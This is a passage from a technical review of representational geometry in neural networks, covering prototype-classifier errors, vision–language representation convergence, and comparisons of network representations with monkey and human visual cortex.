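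Random rotation removes nearly all the deviation along every prototype. It spreads the deviations evenly over 4,096 directions, leaving about 0.024% of the variance along any one prototype. Before the rotation, a typical DINOv3 category had about 6% along its own prototype and 1.4% along its strongest rival's prototype, so the rotation cuts these shares about 240-fold and 60-fold. By the baseline formula, any category with a radius below about 10 should then have almost no errors, and the largest radius in DINOv3 is 4.3.

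The 100% figure thus results largely from the number of dimensions and the modest radii. It does rule out two other explanations, that the deviations are too long or that the prototypes are too close together, because the rotation changes neither the lengths nor the distances. But it adds little to the measured shares, which already show that deviations align with certain prototypes far more than expected by chance.

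Rotating the deviations only within the space spanned by the thousand prototypes, which has at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, would be more informative. The amount of deviation that can affect the classifier would stay the same, but it would no longer be concentrated on particular rivals. Most errors would probably still disappear. Even if all the deviations lay in this space, spreading them evenly would put only about 0.1% of the variance along each direction, which at a radius of 1.5 moves an item by about 5% of the prototype's length. If the experiment confirmed this, it would show that errors occur because deviations are concentrated on a few rivals.

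Rotating each category's deviations separately removes their alignment with the prototypes, but it also destroys directions of variation that categories share, such as a common direction for brightness. Avidan and colleagues describe the rotation as removing only the alignment. The prototype classifier does not use shared directions, so losing them does not affect its accuracy, but other classifiers do use them. *Knowledge Fermentation* (2026), a method for learning new categories from a few examples, finds directions in which many categories vary, confirms them on held-out categories, and shrinks them before comparing items with prototypes. Applying the same random rotation to the deviations of all categories would keep these directions shared and change only their alignment with the prototypes.

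The rotations support a causal claim only about the errors of a classifier applied to stored vectors. They do not show how the network would process a rotated vector, which probably doesn't correspond to any real image.

### A seemingly opposite result

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that training removes deviations in exactly the directions that matter for classification. They measured

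V = (variance of the deviations along the line between two prototypes) / (squared distance between the prototypes)

They trained four kinds of self-supervised image network for 1,000 passes through a subset of ImageNet. V started between 0.5 and 2 and ended between about 0.03 and 0.125. The same ratio, computed with the total variance across all directions, fell only modestly. They also prove that if the prototypes are known exactly, the chance of mistaking one category for another is at most 4V/(1 + 4V), whatever the distribution of the deviations.

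The two results are compatible. The average values for DINOv3 and its strongest rivals give a V of about 0.08, assuming that the two prototypes are equally long, which is within the range that Luthra and colleagues observed after training. Randomly directed deviations of the same size would give about 0.0004, so deviations towards a rival can be small compared with those in an untrained network and still be about 200 times larger than chance.

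### Predicting accuracy from the geometry

Avidan and colleagues then built the alignment into a formula for accuracy. Consider one item and one rival, and measure scores in units of the length of the item's own prototype. The item's own category leads the rival by

(1 − g) + R (σ₁ a − σ₂ b)

where g is the cosine between the two prototypes, σ₁ and σ₂ belong to the own prototype and the rival, and a and b are the item's standardised positions along them. The classifier prefers the rival if this lead is negative. If a and b are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the chance of beating the rival is

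Φ( (1 − g) / (R √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)) )

The full theory combines the 20 strongest rivals, assuming that their scores are independent once the item's own score is known.

Without correction, the theory predicted an average accuracy of 73.4% over the 36 networks, but the actual average was 67.2%. Extreme deviations were more common than in a normal distribution, and they caused many of the errors. Avidan and colleagues compensated by multiplying all the radii in a network by a single number λ, which averaged 1.16. The table gives the results by type of network. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual accuracy for individual categories. The last column shows how much more accurate a trained linear classifier was than the prototype classifier on new items.

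| Networks | Number | Actual accuracy | Predicted without λ | Typical error with λ | Advantage of trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 15 | 81.2% | 87.6% | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Sounds | 3 | 61.3% | 65.7% | 7.6 points | 8.8 points |
| Language, masked word | 4 | 71.5% | 78.5% | 6.2 points | 12.1 points |
| Language, next word | 14 | 52.2% | 58.3% | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |

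With λ, the predicted averages came within one percentage point of the actual ones for each type of network, but this is weak evidence because Avidan and colleagues chose λ to fit the same accuracies. The differences between categories are a better test, since a single λ per network can do little to reproduce them. Predicted and actual accuracies correlated above 0.93 in every network. λ was also larger in networks with more extreme deviations (a correlation of 0.90), which supports the explanation for it. Still, the theory's inputs come from the same items whose accuracy it predicts, so the results show that a few geometric measurements are enough to account for the errors but don't establish that the theory could forecast accuracy on new data.

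When Avidan and colleagues set the correlation ρ to zero, the typical error for image networks rose from 4.7 to 8.4 points. An analyst therefore needs to know both how much variance lies along each prototype and how positions along different prototypes vary together.

The results in the last column of the table limit how far the findings apply to ordinary classifiers. In language models that fill in a masked word, the trained classifier was much more accurate, and the two classifiers agreed less on which words are difficult (a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.87 for image networks). Avidan and colleagues do not identify what additional structure the trained classifier uses in these models.

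### What changes in larger models

Tighter categories did not explain why larger models were more accurate. In the Qwen3 family, the average radius grew from 1.98 in the smallest model to 2.20 in the largest, while accuracy rose from 41% to 57%. The largest DINOv3 model had a larger radius than the next largest and the same accuracy. The radius also did not explain differences in accuracy between layers. Qwen3-32B had a smaller radius in its final layer than three layers earlier, but its accuracy was lower, at 47.0% compared with 56.6%.

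According to Avidan and colleagues, larger models do better because their deviations shift from the rivals towards their own category's prototype and because their prototypes overlap less. The formula for one rival gives a rough idea of how much each change contributes. The table uses average values for the strongest rival in the smallest and largest model of each family. The spread is R times the square root in the formula.

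| Model | Average lead, 1 − g | Spread of the lead | Lead ÷ spread | Accuracy over all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 0.43 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 70.6% |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.2 | 56.6% |

In DINOv3, the spread increased with model size because more of the variance lay along an item's own category prototype. Variation in that direction does some harm because it makes some items score far too low for their own category. The larger model does better in this calculation only because its prototypes are further apart. In Qwen3, the changes in the spread and the prototypes both helped, and the prototypes again contributed more.

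The calculation is crude because it uses averages and a single rival. The quantities also depend on one another, since an item that moves along one prototype also moves along any prototype that overlaps with it. Still, the calculation casts doubt on the claim that the prototypes' arrangement matters little. The arrangement seems unimportant once the deviations are randomised, but in real networks it determines how far an item must deviate before the classifier mislabels it.

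### Category manifolds and learning from few examples

These experiments build on an older theory that treats each category as a manifold, meaning the cloud of points that its items form. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) developed the theory, and Cohen, Chung and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020). They studied a layer's capacity, which is the largest number of categories per unit that a flat boundary can still separate when the categories are randomly assigned to two groups. Capacity is 2 if every category is a single point, and 2/M if each category is an arbitrary set of M points.

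Capacity depends mainly on the radius and dimension of the category manifolds, which the theory measures at the points that determine the boundary. From the input to the last feature layer of AlexNet, the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. Cohen and colleagues also found that inflating the deviations lowered capacity. Replacing the manifolds with balls of the same radius and dimension gave similar capacities. Randomising the positions of the category centres raised capacity, especially in early layers, where the centres were most correlated.

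The centres had a clear effect there partly because the task is different. Capacity concerns arbitrary groupings of the categories, while Avidan and colleagues' classifier picks one category out of hundreds, and most of its errors involve a few rivals. The original theory also assumed that the positions and orientations of the manifolds are unrelated. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) extended it to correlated centres and correlated directions of variation, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) includes a measure of the alignment between centres and directions of variation.

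Research on learning from few examples comes closer to Avidan and colleagues' result. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) took an image network trained on 1,000 categories and tested it on pairs of categories drawn from 1,000 new ones, such as coatis and numbats. A prototype classifier was right 98.6% of the time when each prototype was the average of five images, and 92.0% of the time when each was based on a single image.

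Their theory predicts the error from the distance between the prototypes, the relative sizes of the two categories, the number of dimensions in which the items vary, and the overlap between the deviations and the line joining the prototypes. Other things being equal, a higher number of dimensions lowers capacity, but it helps when there are few examples. A prototype averaged from a few images contains some of their deviations, but in many dimensions these deviations are nearly perpendicular to that of a new item and hardly affect its score. Random rotation is so effective for the same reason.

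More examples reduce every source of error except the overlap. With unlimited examples, the error rate depends on

½ × (distance between the prototypes) / (standard deviation of the deviations along the line joining them)

Sorscher and colleagues had already identified this alignment as the source of the error that remains when the prototypes are exact. They also point out that an optimal linear classifier can avoid some of this error by tilting its boundary to allow for the directions in which items vary. A prototype classifier cannot, which may partly explain why trained classifiers do better in Avidan and colleagues' data.

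### What separate comparisons miss

Comparing prototypes and deviations separately cannot detect how the two are aligned. Suppose two categories have prototypes (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and each has two items that deviate from its prototype by 3 in opposite directions. In network one, the deviations lie along the first axis, so the left category's items are at −5 and 1 and the right category's are at −1 and 5. A prototype classifier misclassifies half of them. In network two, the deviations lie along the second axis, and the classifier classifies all of them correctly.

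The two networks have the same distances between prototypes, within categories and between deviation vectors. The average squared distance between items of different categories is also 34 in both. Only the individual distances between these items differ, because the cross term has changed. Their squares are 4, 16, 16 and 100 in network one and 16, 16, 52 and 52 in network two.

DINOv3 and its rotated copy are a large-scale version of this example. RSA with Euclidean distance would give perfect agreement both between their prototypes and within categories, yet the classifier gets 14.5% of the items wrong in one and none in the other. With the same rotation for every category, the full geometry of the deviations would also match. A comparison of whole items would detect the difference, but its score would not show where the difference came from.

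An analyst can measure the alignment directly by tabulating, for each network, the share of each category's deviation variance that lies along each prototype. The rows and columns are categories, so the tables of two networks match entry by entry and can be compared with an ordinary correlation. Two copies of a network could agree closely on this table even if their within-category distances differ. In DINOv3, the own prototype and the 20 strongest rivals account for only about an eighth of the deviation variance, if their directions are treated as perpendicular. Most of what a within-category comparison measures therefore probably has little effect on how the network's items are classified.

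## Vision and language models compared by sample and by concept

Researchers can use captioned photographs to compare a vision network with a language model, even if the first learned only from photographs and the second only from text. Row 7 of the vision network's activation table represents a photograph and row 7 of the language model's table represents its caption, so the same measures apply.

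Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and train on more data, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. In their view, the representations converge on a common statistical model of the world. Later critics accept that vision and language models have somewhat similar representations, but dispute how detailed the similarity is.

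### Agreement about neighbours

The main evidence for the hypothesis is neighbour overlap. For each photograph, the analyst finds the k nearest photographs in the vision network and, for its caption, the k nearest captions in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all photographs:

overlap = average of (number of shared neighbours) / k

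If three of a leopard photograph's ten nearest neighbours are also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap for that photograph is 0.3. Two unrelated representations of n items have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours counted for each item. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and k = 10, so the chance level was just under 0.01. They found that better language models had a higher overlap with vision networks, but the trend was only very weak when they used CKA.

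Gröger and colleagues examined whether network size could explain such trends. Besides the effect of width on CKA, they found an effect of depth: researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, repeated the whole layer search, and rescaled the scores so that the 95th percentile of the shuffled results became zero.

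Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The networks agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on the distances to them. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a global geometry.

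However, the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are not very close. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car might be a bus because the collection contains nothing more similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs. The overlap between the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour of a car might be a car in the same pose for the vision network, but a caption about the same model of car in any pose for the language model.

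Overlap fell less in the larger collection for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models, which kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad neighbourhoods but rarely on the closest match. Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, or about 1%, so the local agreement they found is agreement on broad neighbourhoods.

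Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend when ability was measured with reasoning tests. Poor captions may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between overlap and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were shortened to a tenth of their length, so clean, informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. However, this study also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so it doesn't show agreement about fine detail.

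The training task may be another limit. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that models trained separately on two modalities (kinds of input, such as images and text) learn the same representation up to a rotation under two conditions. Both modalities must depict the same world, and the pairs of inputs that training treats as related must correspond to the same states of that world. They argue that this result explains why language models only partly match vision networks. Their text encoder, with 109 million weights, matched vision networks better than next-token models 660 times its size did.

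### Prototypes and deviations on the same photographs

Koepke and colleagues also compared the modalities at several levels, using ImageNet photographs and machine-written captions of up to 500 words. They applied RSA to all items, to the prototypes of the 1,000 classes, and to the items within each class, averaging the within-class results over classes. As a reference, they compared two vision networks with each other.

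| Comparison of vision with language | Score as a share of the agreement between vision networks |
|---|---|
| All items, CKA | 83–92% |
| All items, RSA | 51–58% |
| Items within each class, RSA | 77–85% |
| Class prototypes, RSA | at most 84% (0.79 compared with 0.94 or more) |

They conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but organise the details differently, and differ most in the finest details. The percentages don't fit this conclusion neatly. As a percentage of the agreement among vision networks, agreement between vision and language models is about as high within classes as between prototypes, and by far the lowest when all items are compared. The disagreement may therefore lie in how the deviations of different classes relate to each other, which the prototype and within-class comparisons don't measure. Alternatively, vision networks may agree less with each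 other within classes, which would make a high percentage easier to reach.

A further test by Koepke and colleagues supports their conclusion better. They kept only the few directions in which the items vary most, then added the rest step by step. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA was 0.75 with three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Across twelve language models, adding the remaining directions lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.25 for items, but only by 0.05 to 0.08 for prototypes. Averaging over a class thus removes much of the disagreement in the directions in which items vary less.

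The weak directions could contain noise or real details. Koepke and colleagues found that adding them lowered agreement by only 0.02 between two vision networks and 0.003 between two language models. Noise specific to each network would have lowered these scores as well, so the weak directions probably contain details that networks of one modality share, such as pose in photographs or wording in captions. Koepke and colleagues also argue that the directions contain real structure because the distances within each network keep approaching its full set of distances as more directions are added. This is weaker evidence, since the match must be perfect once all directions are included, even if the added directions are pure noise.

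### Directions from one input to another

RSA compares how far apart two inputs are, but not the direction from one to the other. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared these directions, called displacements, in 25 vision networks and 19 language models. For each pair of networks, they used the following procedure:

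1. Reduce each network's activation vectors to 500 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance.
2. Whiten the result, meaning that every remaining direction is rescaled to have the same variance.
3. Use 10,000 matched inputs to find the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two networks.
4. Take 10,000 other inputs, draw random pairs i and j from them, and calculate

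displacement similarity = average of cos(a_i − a_j, b_i − b_j)

Here a and b are the aligned vectors in the two networks. A score of 1 means every displacement, such as from a dog to a cat, points in the same direction in both networks. Whitening makes a high score harder to reach, because weak directions count as much as strong ones.

Shang and colleagues used this measure on samples and on concepts. The samples were photographs and captions from Flickr30k. The concepts were category prototypes for the classes shared by ImageNet-22K, a large version of ImageNet, and a collection of words. The table also includes pointwise similarity, cos(a_i, b_i), which compares the two representations of a single input.

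| Networks compared | Displacements, samples | Displacements, concepts | Pointwise, samples | Pointwise, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision with vision | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Language with language | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Vision with language | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Concepts had higher displacement similarity than samples, by 0.28 between vision networks, 0.18 between language models and 0.19 across modalities (before rounding). For samples, networks with random, untrained weights had a displacement similarity near zero, so the agreement comes from training rather than the networks' design. The same baseline would be useful for concepts, because averaging many photographs of frogs leaves a greenish image, and even untrained networks might represent average colours consistently.

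Shang and colleagues conclude that trained networks converge on a shared model of reality made up of directions rather than positions. But two inputs picked at random almost always belong to different categories, so the displacement between them combines the difference between their prototypes with the difference between their deviations. The score therefore does not resolve Koepke and colleagues' objection about fine detail. Pairs from the same category would isolate the deviations, and Shang and colleagues list such pairs as one possibility for future work.

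### Why pointwise scores are lower

Most of the gap between displacement and pointwise similarity probably comes from a step in data preparation, although the gap seems to support the idea that networks share directions but not positions. After aligning the networks, Shang and colleagues add each network's mean vector back to all its points. The mean is part of both a_i and a_j, so it cancels in their displacement, but it affects every pointwise cosine.

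If the points stay centred on zero, the two measures should give nearly the same score. For independently drawn inputs i and j,

average of (a_i − a_j)·(b_i − b_j) = 2 × average of a_i·b_i

because a_i·b_j and a_j·b_i average to zero. The squared lengths of the displacements are also twice those of the points on average, so the factor of 2 cancels in the cosine. The equality is only approximate when points vary a lot in length.

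Suppose each network's mean is as long as a typical centred point and the two means are perpendicular. Adding the means back doubles the squared lengths but leaves the average inner product unchanged, so a score of 0.73 becomes about 0.37. The language models scored 0.73 for displacements and 0.36 for points. The true lengths of the means may differ from those assumed here, but the example shows the means could account for the whole gap. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that subtracting the mean and normalising the vectors consistently raised agreement between networks, which fits this explanation.

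Shang and colleagues also report training experiments in which the two scores changed independently. When they trained a vision network to copy another network's activation vectors, pointwise similarity in the deep layers rose from 0.32 to 0.70 and displacement similarity from 0.48 to 0.62. Copying the vectors also copies their mean, which would explain why pointwise similarity overtook displacement similarity. When they trained the network to copy only the similarities between images, displacement similarity rose to 0.74 while pointwise similarity stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. Computing pointwise similarity with the means removed would show whether these results reflect anything beyond changes in the means.

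### Samples and concepts from different datasets

The samples and concepts come from different datasets, so the higher scores for concepts do not isolate the effect of averaging. Flickr30k mainly shows people and animals in everyday situations, while the ImageNet categories include plants, animals, tools and buildings. A wider range of inputs can raise agreement by itself. If two networks' shared and unshared variance are equal, their expected similarity is 0.5. If more diverse inputs triple the shared variance and leave the unshared variance unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.75 without any averaging.

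The text also differs, because a caption describes a whole scene and a concept corresponds to a word. The 500 dimensions differ too, because Shang and colleagues fitted the PCA, whitening and rotation separately for samples and concepts. For concepts, PCA keeps the directions that distinguish categories, whereas for samples it also keeps directions that distinguish photographs of the same kind of thing.

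Koepke and colleagues' results are a better guide because their items and prototypes came from the same collection. RSA between vision and language was about 0.55 for items in their example pair and 0.79 for prototypes. This suggests that averaging raises agreement, although RSA and displacement similarity are different measures.

Using fewer dimensions has a similar effect to averaging. With 20 dimensions instead of 500, displacement similarity for samples was 0.69 between vision networks, 0.84 between language models and 0.43 across modalities. For vision networks, this is nearly as high as the 0.73 for concepts, and in the other two cases it closes well over half of the gap between samples and concepts. Herbst and colleagues similarly found that neighbour overlap on the Wikipedia pairs stayed the same or improved slightly for most models when they kept only 40% of the variance. Much of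 the advantage of concepts might therefore come from discarding weak directions, which does not require categories.

### Parents, children and siblings

To explain why concepts agree so well, Shang and colleagues looked at how concepts are arranged within a single network. They took parent and child concepts, such as "mammal" and "dog", from WordNet. They found three patterns:

- The prototypes of a child and its parent have a cosine of about 0.72.
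- The displacement from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent on average.
- The displacements from a parent to two of its children have a cosine of about −0.30.

They interpret this as a hierarchy in which each child adds its own features to those of the parent, in directions that leave the parent's features unchanged. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived a similar structure in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* and tested it in the language model Gemma with 957 concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that those results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and appear even where no hierarchy exists.

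Averaging is an even simpler possible source of Shang and colleagues' patterns. If a parent's prototype p is the average of its k children's prototypes, the displacements from p to the children sum to zero, so their inner products with p also average to zero. This produces the second pattern for any set of children, related or not. As with other centred prototypes, the typical cosine between the displacements is −1/(k − 1). This is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five, so the observed −0.30 is what one would expect from averaging alone in families of four or five.

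WordNet families vary in size, so the average cosine depends on how they are weighted. For example, families with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 children have expected cosines of −1, −0.25, −0.11, −0.05 and −0.02. The average is −0.29 if every family counts equally, but much closer to zero if every pair of siblings counts equally.

Shang and colleagues do not say whether a parent's prototype includes its children's images. If the parent's images were entirely separate and the children shared only the parent's features, subtracting the same parent vector from both children would tend to make the cosine positive. A negative cosine therefore suggests that the parent prototypes lie close to the average of their children, either because parent and children share images or because the parent's own images are a similar mixture.

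As a control, Shang and colleagues replaced the parent with a random, unrelated concept. The three values changed from 0.72, 0 and −0.30 to 0, −0.71 and 0.73. The control shows that a parent differs from a random concept, but any vector near the average of the children would pass the same test. The −0.71 follows from geometry, because the displacement between two perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector it starts from.

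A better control would form artificial families from unrelated concepts, matching the sizes of the real families, and use each family's average as its parent. For k unrelated concept vectors of equal length, the cosine between a child and such a parent is 1/√k, or 0.71 for two children, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten. A cosine of 0.72 in families of four or more would therefore show that the children are related. The other two patterns would probably appear in the artificial families too.

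Shang and colleagues use the hierarchy to explain why samples agree across networks. In their account, a sample is a weighted combination of concepts, so samples agree because concepts do. In a simulation with 84 concepts, disturbing the concepts' arrangement also lowered the agreement between samples. However, they built the simulated samples by combining concepts, so the result shows that the explanation is coherent but not that real networks work this way.

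### Averaging captions and images

Averaging can also raise agreement when all the captions describe a single photograph. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, tested this with 1,000 photographs from the MS-COCO collection, each with five human-written captions. They trained a linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations on new items.

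Predictions improved steadily as He and colleagues averaged the representations of more captions per photograph. When they added machine-written paraphrases to the human captions, the benefit levelled off at about ten captions. They also generated several images for each caption, and averaging their representations helped up to about seven images. When they shuffled the pairs so that photographs and captions no longer matched, the scores stayed near zero however many representations they averaged.

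He and colleagues conclude that averaging brings out a core of meaning that vision and language share. The shuffled pairs rule out the possibility that averaging raises any score, even between unrelated inputs. They don't rule out noise reduction. Suppose that the captions' true representations have a variance of 1, that each caption adds random variation with variance v, and that the true correlation with the photographs is r. With the average of n captions, the expected correlation is

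r / √(1 + v/n)

For r = 0.6 and v = 1, the correlation is 0.42 with one caption, 0.55 with five and 0.58 with fifteen. The curve rises and then levels off, as in the experiment. For shuffled pairs r is zero, so the correlation stays at zero however many captions there are. Noise reduction therefore predicts both results.

Two other findings fit the idea that averaging reduces noise. Averaging captions helped mainly when predicting language from vision, and averaging images helped mainly when predicting vision from language. This would be expected if averaging removes unpredictable variation from the regression's target. Averaging also helped when the captions contained only nouns or had their words in random order. He and colleagues mention noise reduction as a possible explanation and leave it for future work.

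Computing the split-half reliability of each photograph's captions could test this explanation. Dividing the correlation between vision and language by the square root of this reliability removes the effect of noise. If the corrected score stays the same as n grows, noise reduction explains the benefit of averaging. If it still rises, averaging must do something else as well.

### Shared meaning or less detail

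Prototypes may agree well because networks represent the meaning of categories similarly, or because averaging removes noise and details that the networks represent differently. Both explanations can be partly true, and their relative importance probably depends on the networks compared.

Lost detail seems to matter more than noise in comparisons between vision and language models. A caption may leave out a leopard's exact pose, which a photograph shows, and the photograph doesn't contain the caption's wording. In Koepke and colleagues' experiments, longer captions closed only part of the gap between the two kinds of model, and the improvement levelled off between 100 and 250 words. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, and the models also seem to organise the information they share differently.

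Two networks of the same modality receive identical inputs, so missing information cannot explain their disagreement. Some of the disagreement may be noise from limited training data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about frequent words than about rare ones, roughly as expected if the error were inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency. Different random seeds may add to the disagreement between vision networks, as in Mehrer and colleagues' experiment.

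A simple calculation shows what averaging should do to displacement similarity. Let r_p be the similarity for prototypes and r_d the similarity for deviations, and let w be the prototypes' share of the squared length of the displacements between single items. For averages of n items from the same category, the expected similarity is approximately

(w r_p + (1 − w) r_d / n) / (w + (1 − w) / n)

With w = 0.3, r_p = 0.8 and r_d = 0.3, the results are:

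| Items per average | Real categories | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Averaging over random groups shrinks the prototype part and the deviation part equally, so the similarity does not change, provided the analyst fits the PCA, whitening and rotation once on single items and uses them for every row of the table. Any grouping of similar items would give a higher similarity than random groups, so a random-grouping control can't separate the two explanations.

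To test whether the categories' meaning matters, the analyst could compare them with groups that are equally tight but have no common meaning. These groups could be made by clustering the same ImageNet photographs by colour and layout, choosing clusters whose averages account for the same share w of the variation in both networks as the real categories do. If the real categories still gave a higher similarity between the networks, their meaning would matter. If the similarity were the same, averaging any similar items would be enough to explain the result.

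This is easiest for two vision networks, because captions seldom describe colour and layout closely enough to form equally tight groups in a language model. For vision and language, the analyst can instead subtract the category prototypes and measure r_d directly. A value near zero would mean the networks share little beyond the categories. Koepke and colleagues' within-class scores suggest the value is above zero, so the shared structure probably includes some differences between members of the same category.

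## Vision networks compared with brains and people

A vision network and a brain area can have strongly correlated distance matrices just because both separate animals from objects. With 50 pictures of animals and 50 of objects, for example, the average distance in both systems might be 1 within a group and 2 between groups. Individual distances might vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently in the two systems. The group difference would then contribute a variance of about 0.25 and the individual variation 0.09, so the expected correlation would be 0.25/0.34, or about 0.74, over all 4,950 pairs, but zero over the pairs within each group.

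Categories also explain much of how people judge similarity. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) found that deep networks predicted people's similarity judgements better than feature-based models did, but no better than category-based models (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*). A good match with people's judgements therefore doesn't show that a network captures anything finer than the categories.

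### Human and monkey visual cortex

Neuroscientists faced this problem when they compared monkeys with people. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) analysed the responses of two monkeys and four people to the same 92 pictures. The responses came from inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that responds to whole objects. The monkey data came from 674 single neurons and the human data from brain scans, with 316 voxels per person. RSA let them compare the two kinds of recording directly.

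In both species, the main division was between animate and inanimate things, and faces and bodies formed clusters among the animate ones. The distances had a correlation of 0.49 between the species. To find out whether the shared categories explained all of this, Kriegeskorte and colleagues repeated the comparison within smaller sets of pictures:

| Pairs of pictures | Correlation between species |
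|---|---|
| All | 0.49 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| Both natural objects | 0.19 |
| Both artificial objects | 0.23 |
| Both faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 |
| Both animal faces | 0.12 |
| Both bodies, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Both human bodies | 0.53 |
| Both animal bodies | 0.12 |

They conclude that the two species also distinguish the members of a category in similar ways. But many of these sets contain smaller categories, which weakens the evidence. Animate things include faces and bodies, and the difference between those two groups could account for much of the 0.51 correlation. Faces correlate at 0.31 when human and animal faces are mixed, but not significantly within either kind. The human bodies included whole bodies and body parts. The modest correlations for natural and artificial objects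 are probably the best evidence of finer agreement, although these sets may have subgroups too.

Some of the finer agreement may also come from simple visual features. In people, early visual cortex had almost no category structure, yet its distances correlated at 0.38 with those in IT, and the two areas agreed within the animate and inanimate groups. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest that shape similarity carries over from the early areas to IT. Two visual systems could therefore agree within categories because both respond to shape, without sharing finer knowledge of the objects.

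### Noise ceilings within categories

The missing correlation for human faces may mean that people and monkeys represent individual faces differently, or that the measurements are too noisy to show a match. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found some support for a species difference, because human faces lay further apart in human IT than in monkey IT. But they note that measuring 92 pictures separately makes each estimate noisier, and that 12 faces give only 66 distances.

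A noise ceiling helps to separate these explanations. It is the score a perfect model could be expected to reach, given the noise in the brain data. Averaging over repeated presentations of a picture reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, whereas network activations don't have this noise.

The same amount of noise does more damage within categories, because the true distances vary less there. In this example, the reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance, and the ceiling is its square root:

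| Pairs compared | True variance | Noise variance | Reliability | Ceiling for a noiseless network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Pairs within categories | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All pairs, more repetitions | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Pairs within categories, more repetitions | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

With the noise in the first two rows, a network that scores 0.60 over all pairs and 0.40 within categories reaches 68% of the all-pairs ceiling and 80% of the within-category ceiling. Relative to the ceilings, the network therefore matches better within categories, even though its score there is lower.

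An analyst can estimate a within-category ceiling from the split-half reliability of the brain data, using only pairs of items from the same category. If this reliability is close to zero, the data cannot show whether any network matches the brain within categories. Comparing each person with the average of the others gives a different ceiling, which treats real differences between people as noise.

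### Networks and tools

Early comparisons of networks with IT mostly concerned broad categories. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 models with human and monkey IT. Models that performed better clustered the pictures more strongly by category, which made them more like IT. In *Deep convolutional neural net model explains IT object representational space*, from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, one network's match with human IT increased from layer to layer. The match reached the noise ceiling when the researchers reweighted the last layers to emphasise the same semantic dimensions as IT. Since categories account for much of the variation among all pairs, reaching this ceiling doesn't rule out disagreement within categories.

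Later studies used narrower sets of pictures. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* included a separate set of 72 everyday objects, so that the difference between animate and inanimate things could not produce a match. Lee (2021), in *Which deep learning model can best explain object representations of within-category exemplars?*, used only tools, with ten photographs of each of 80 kinds.

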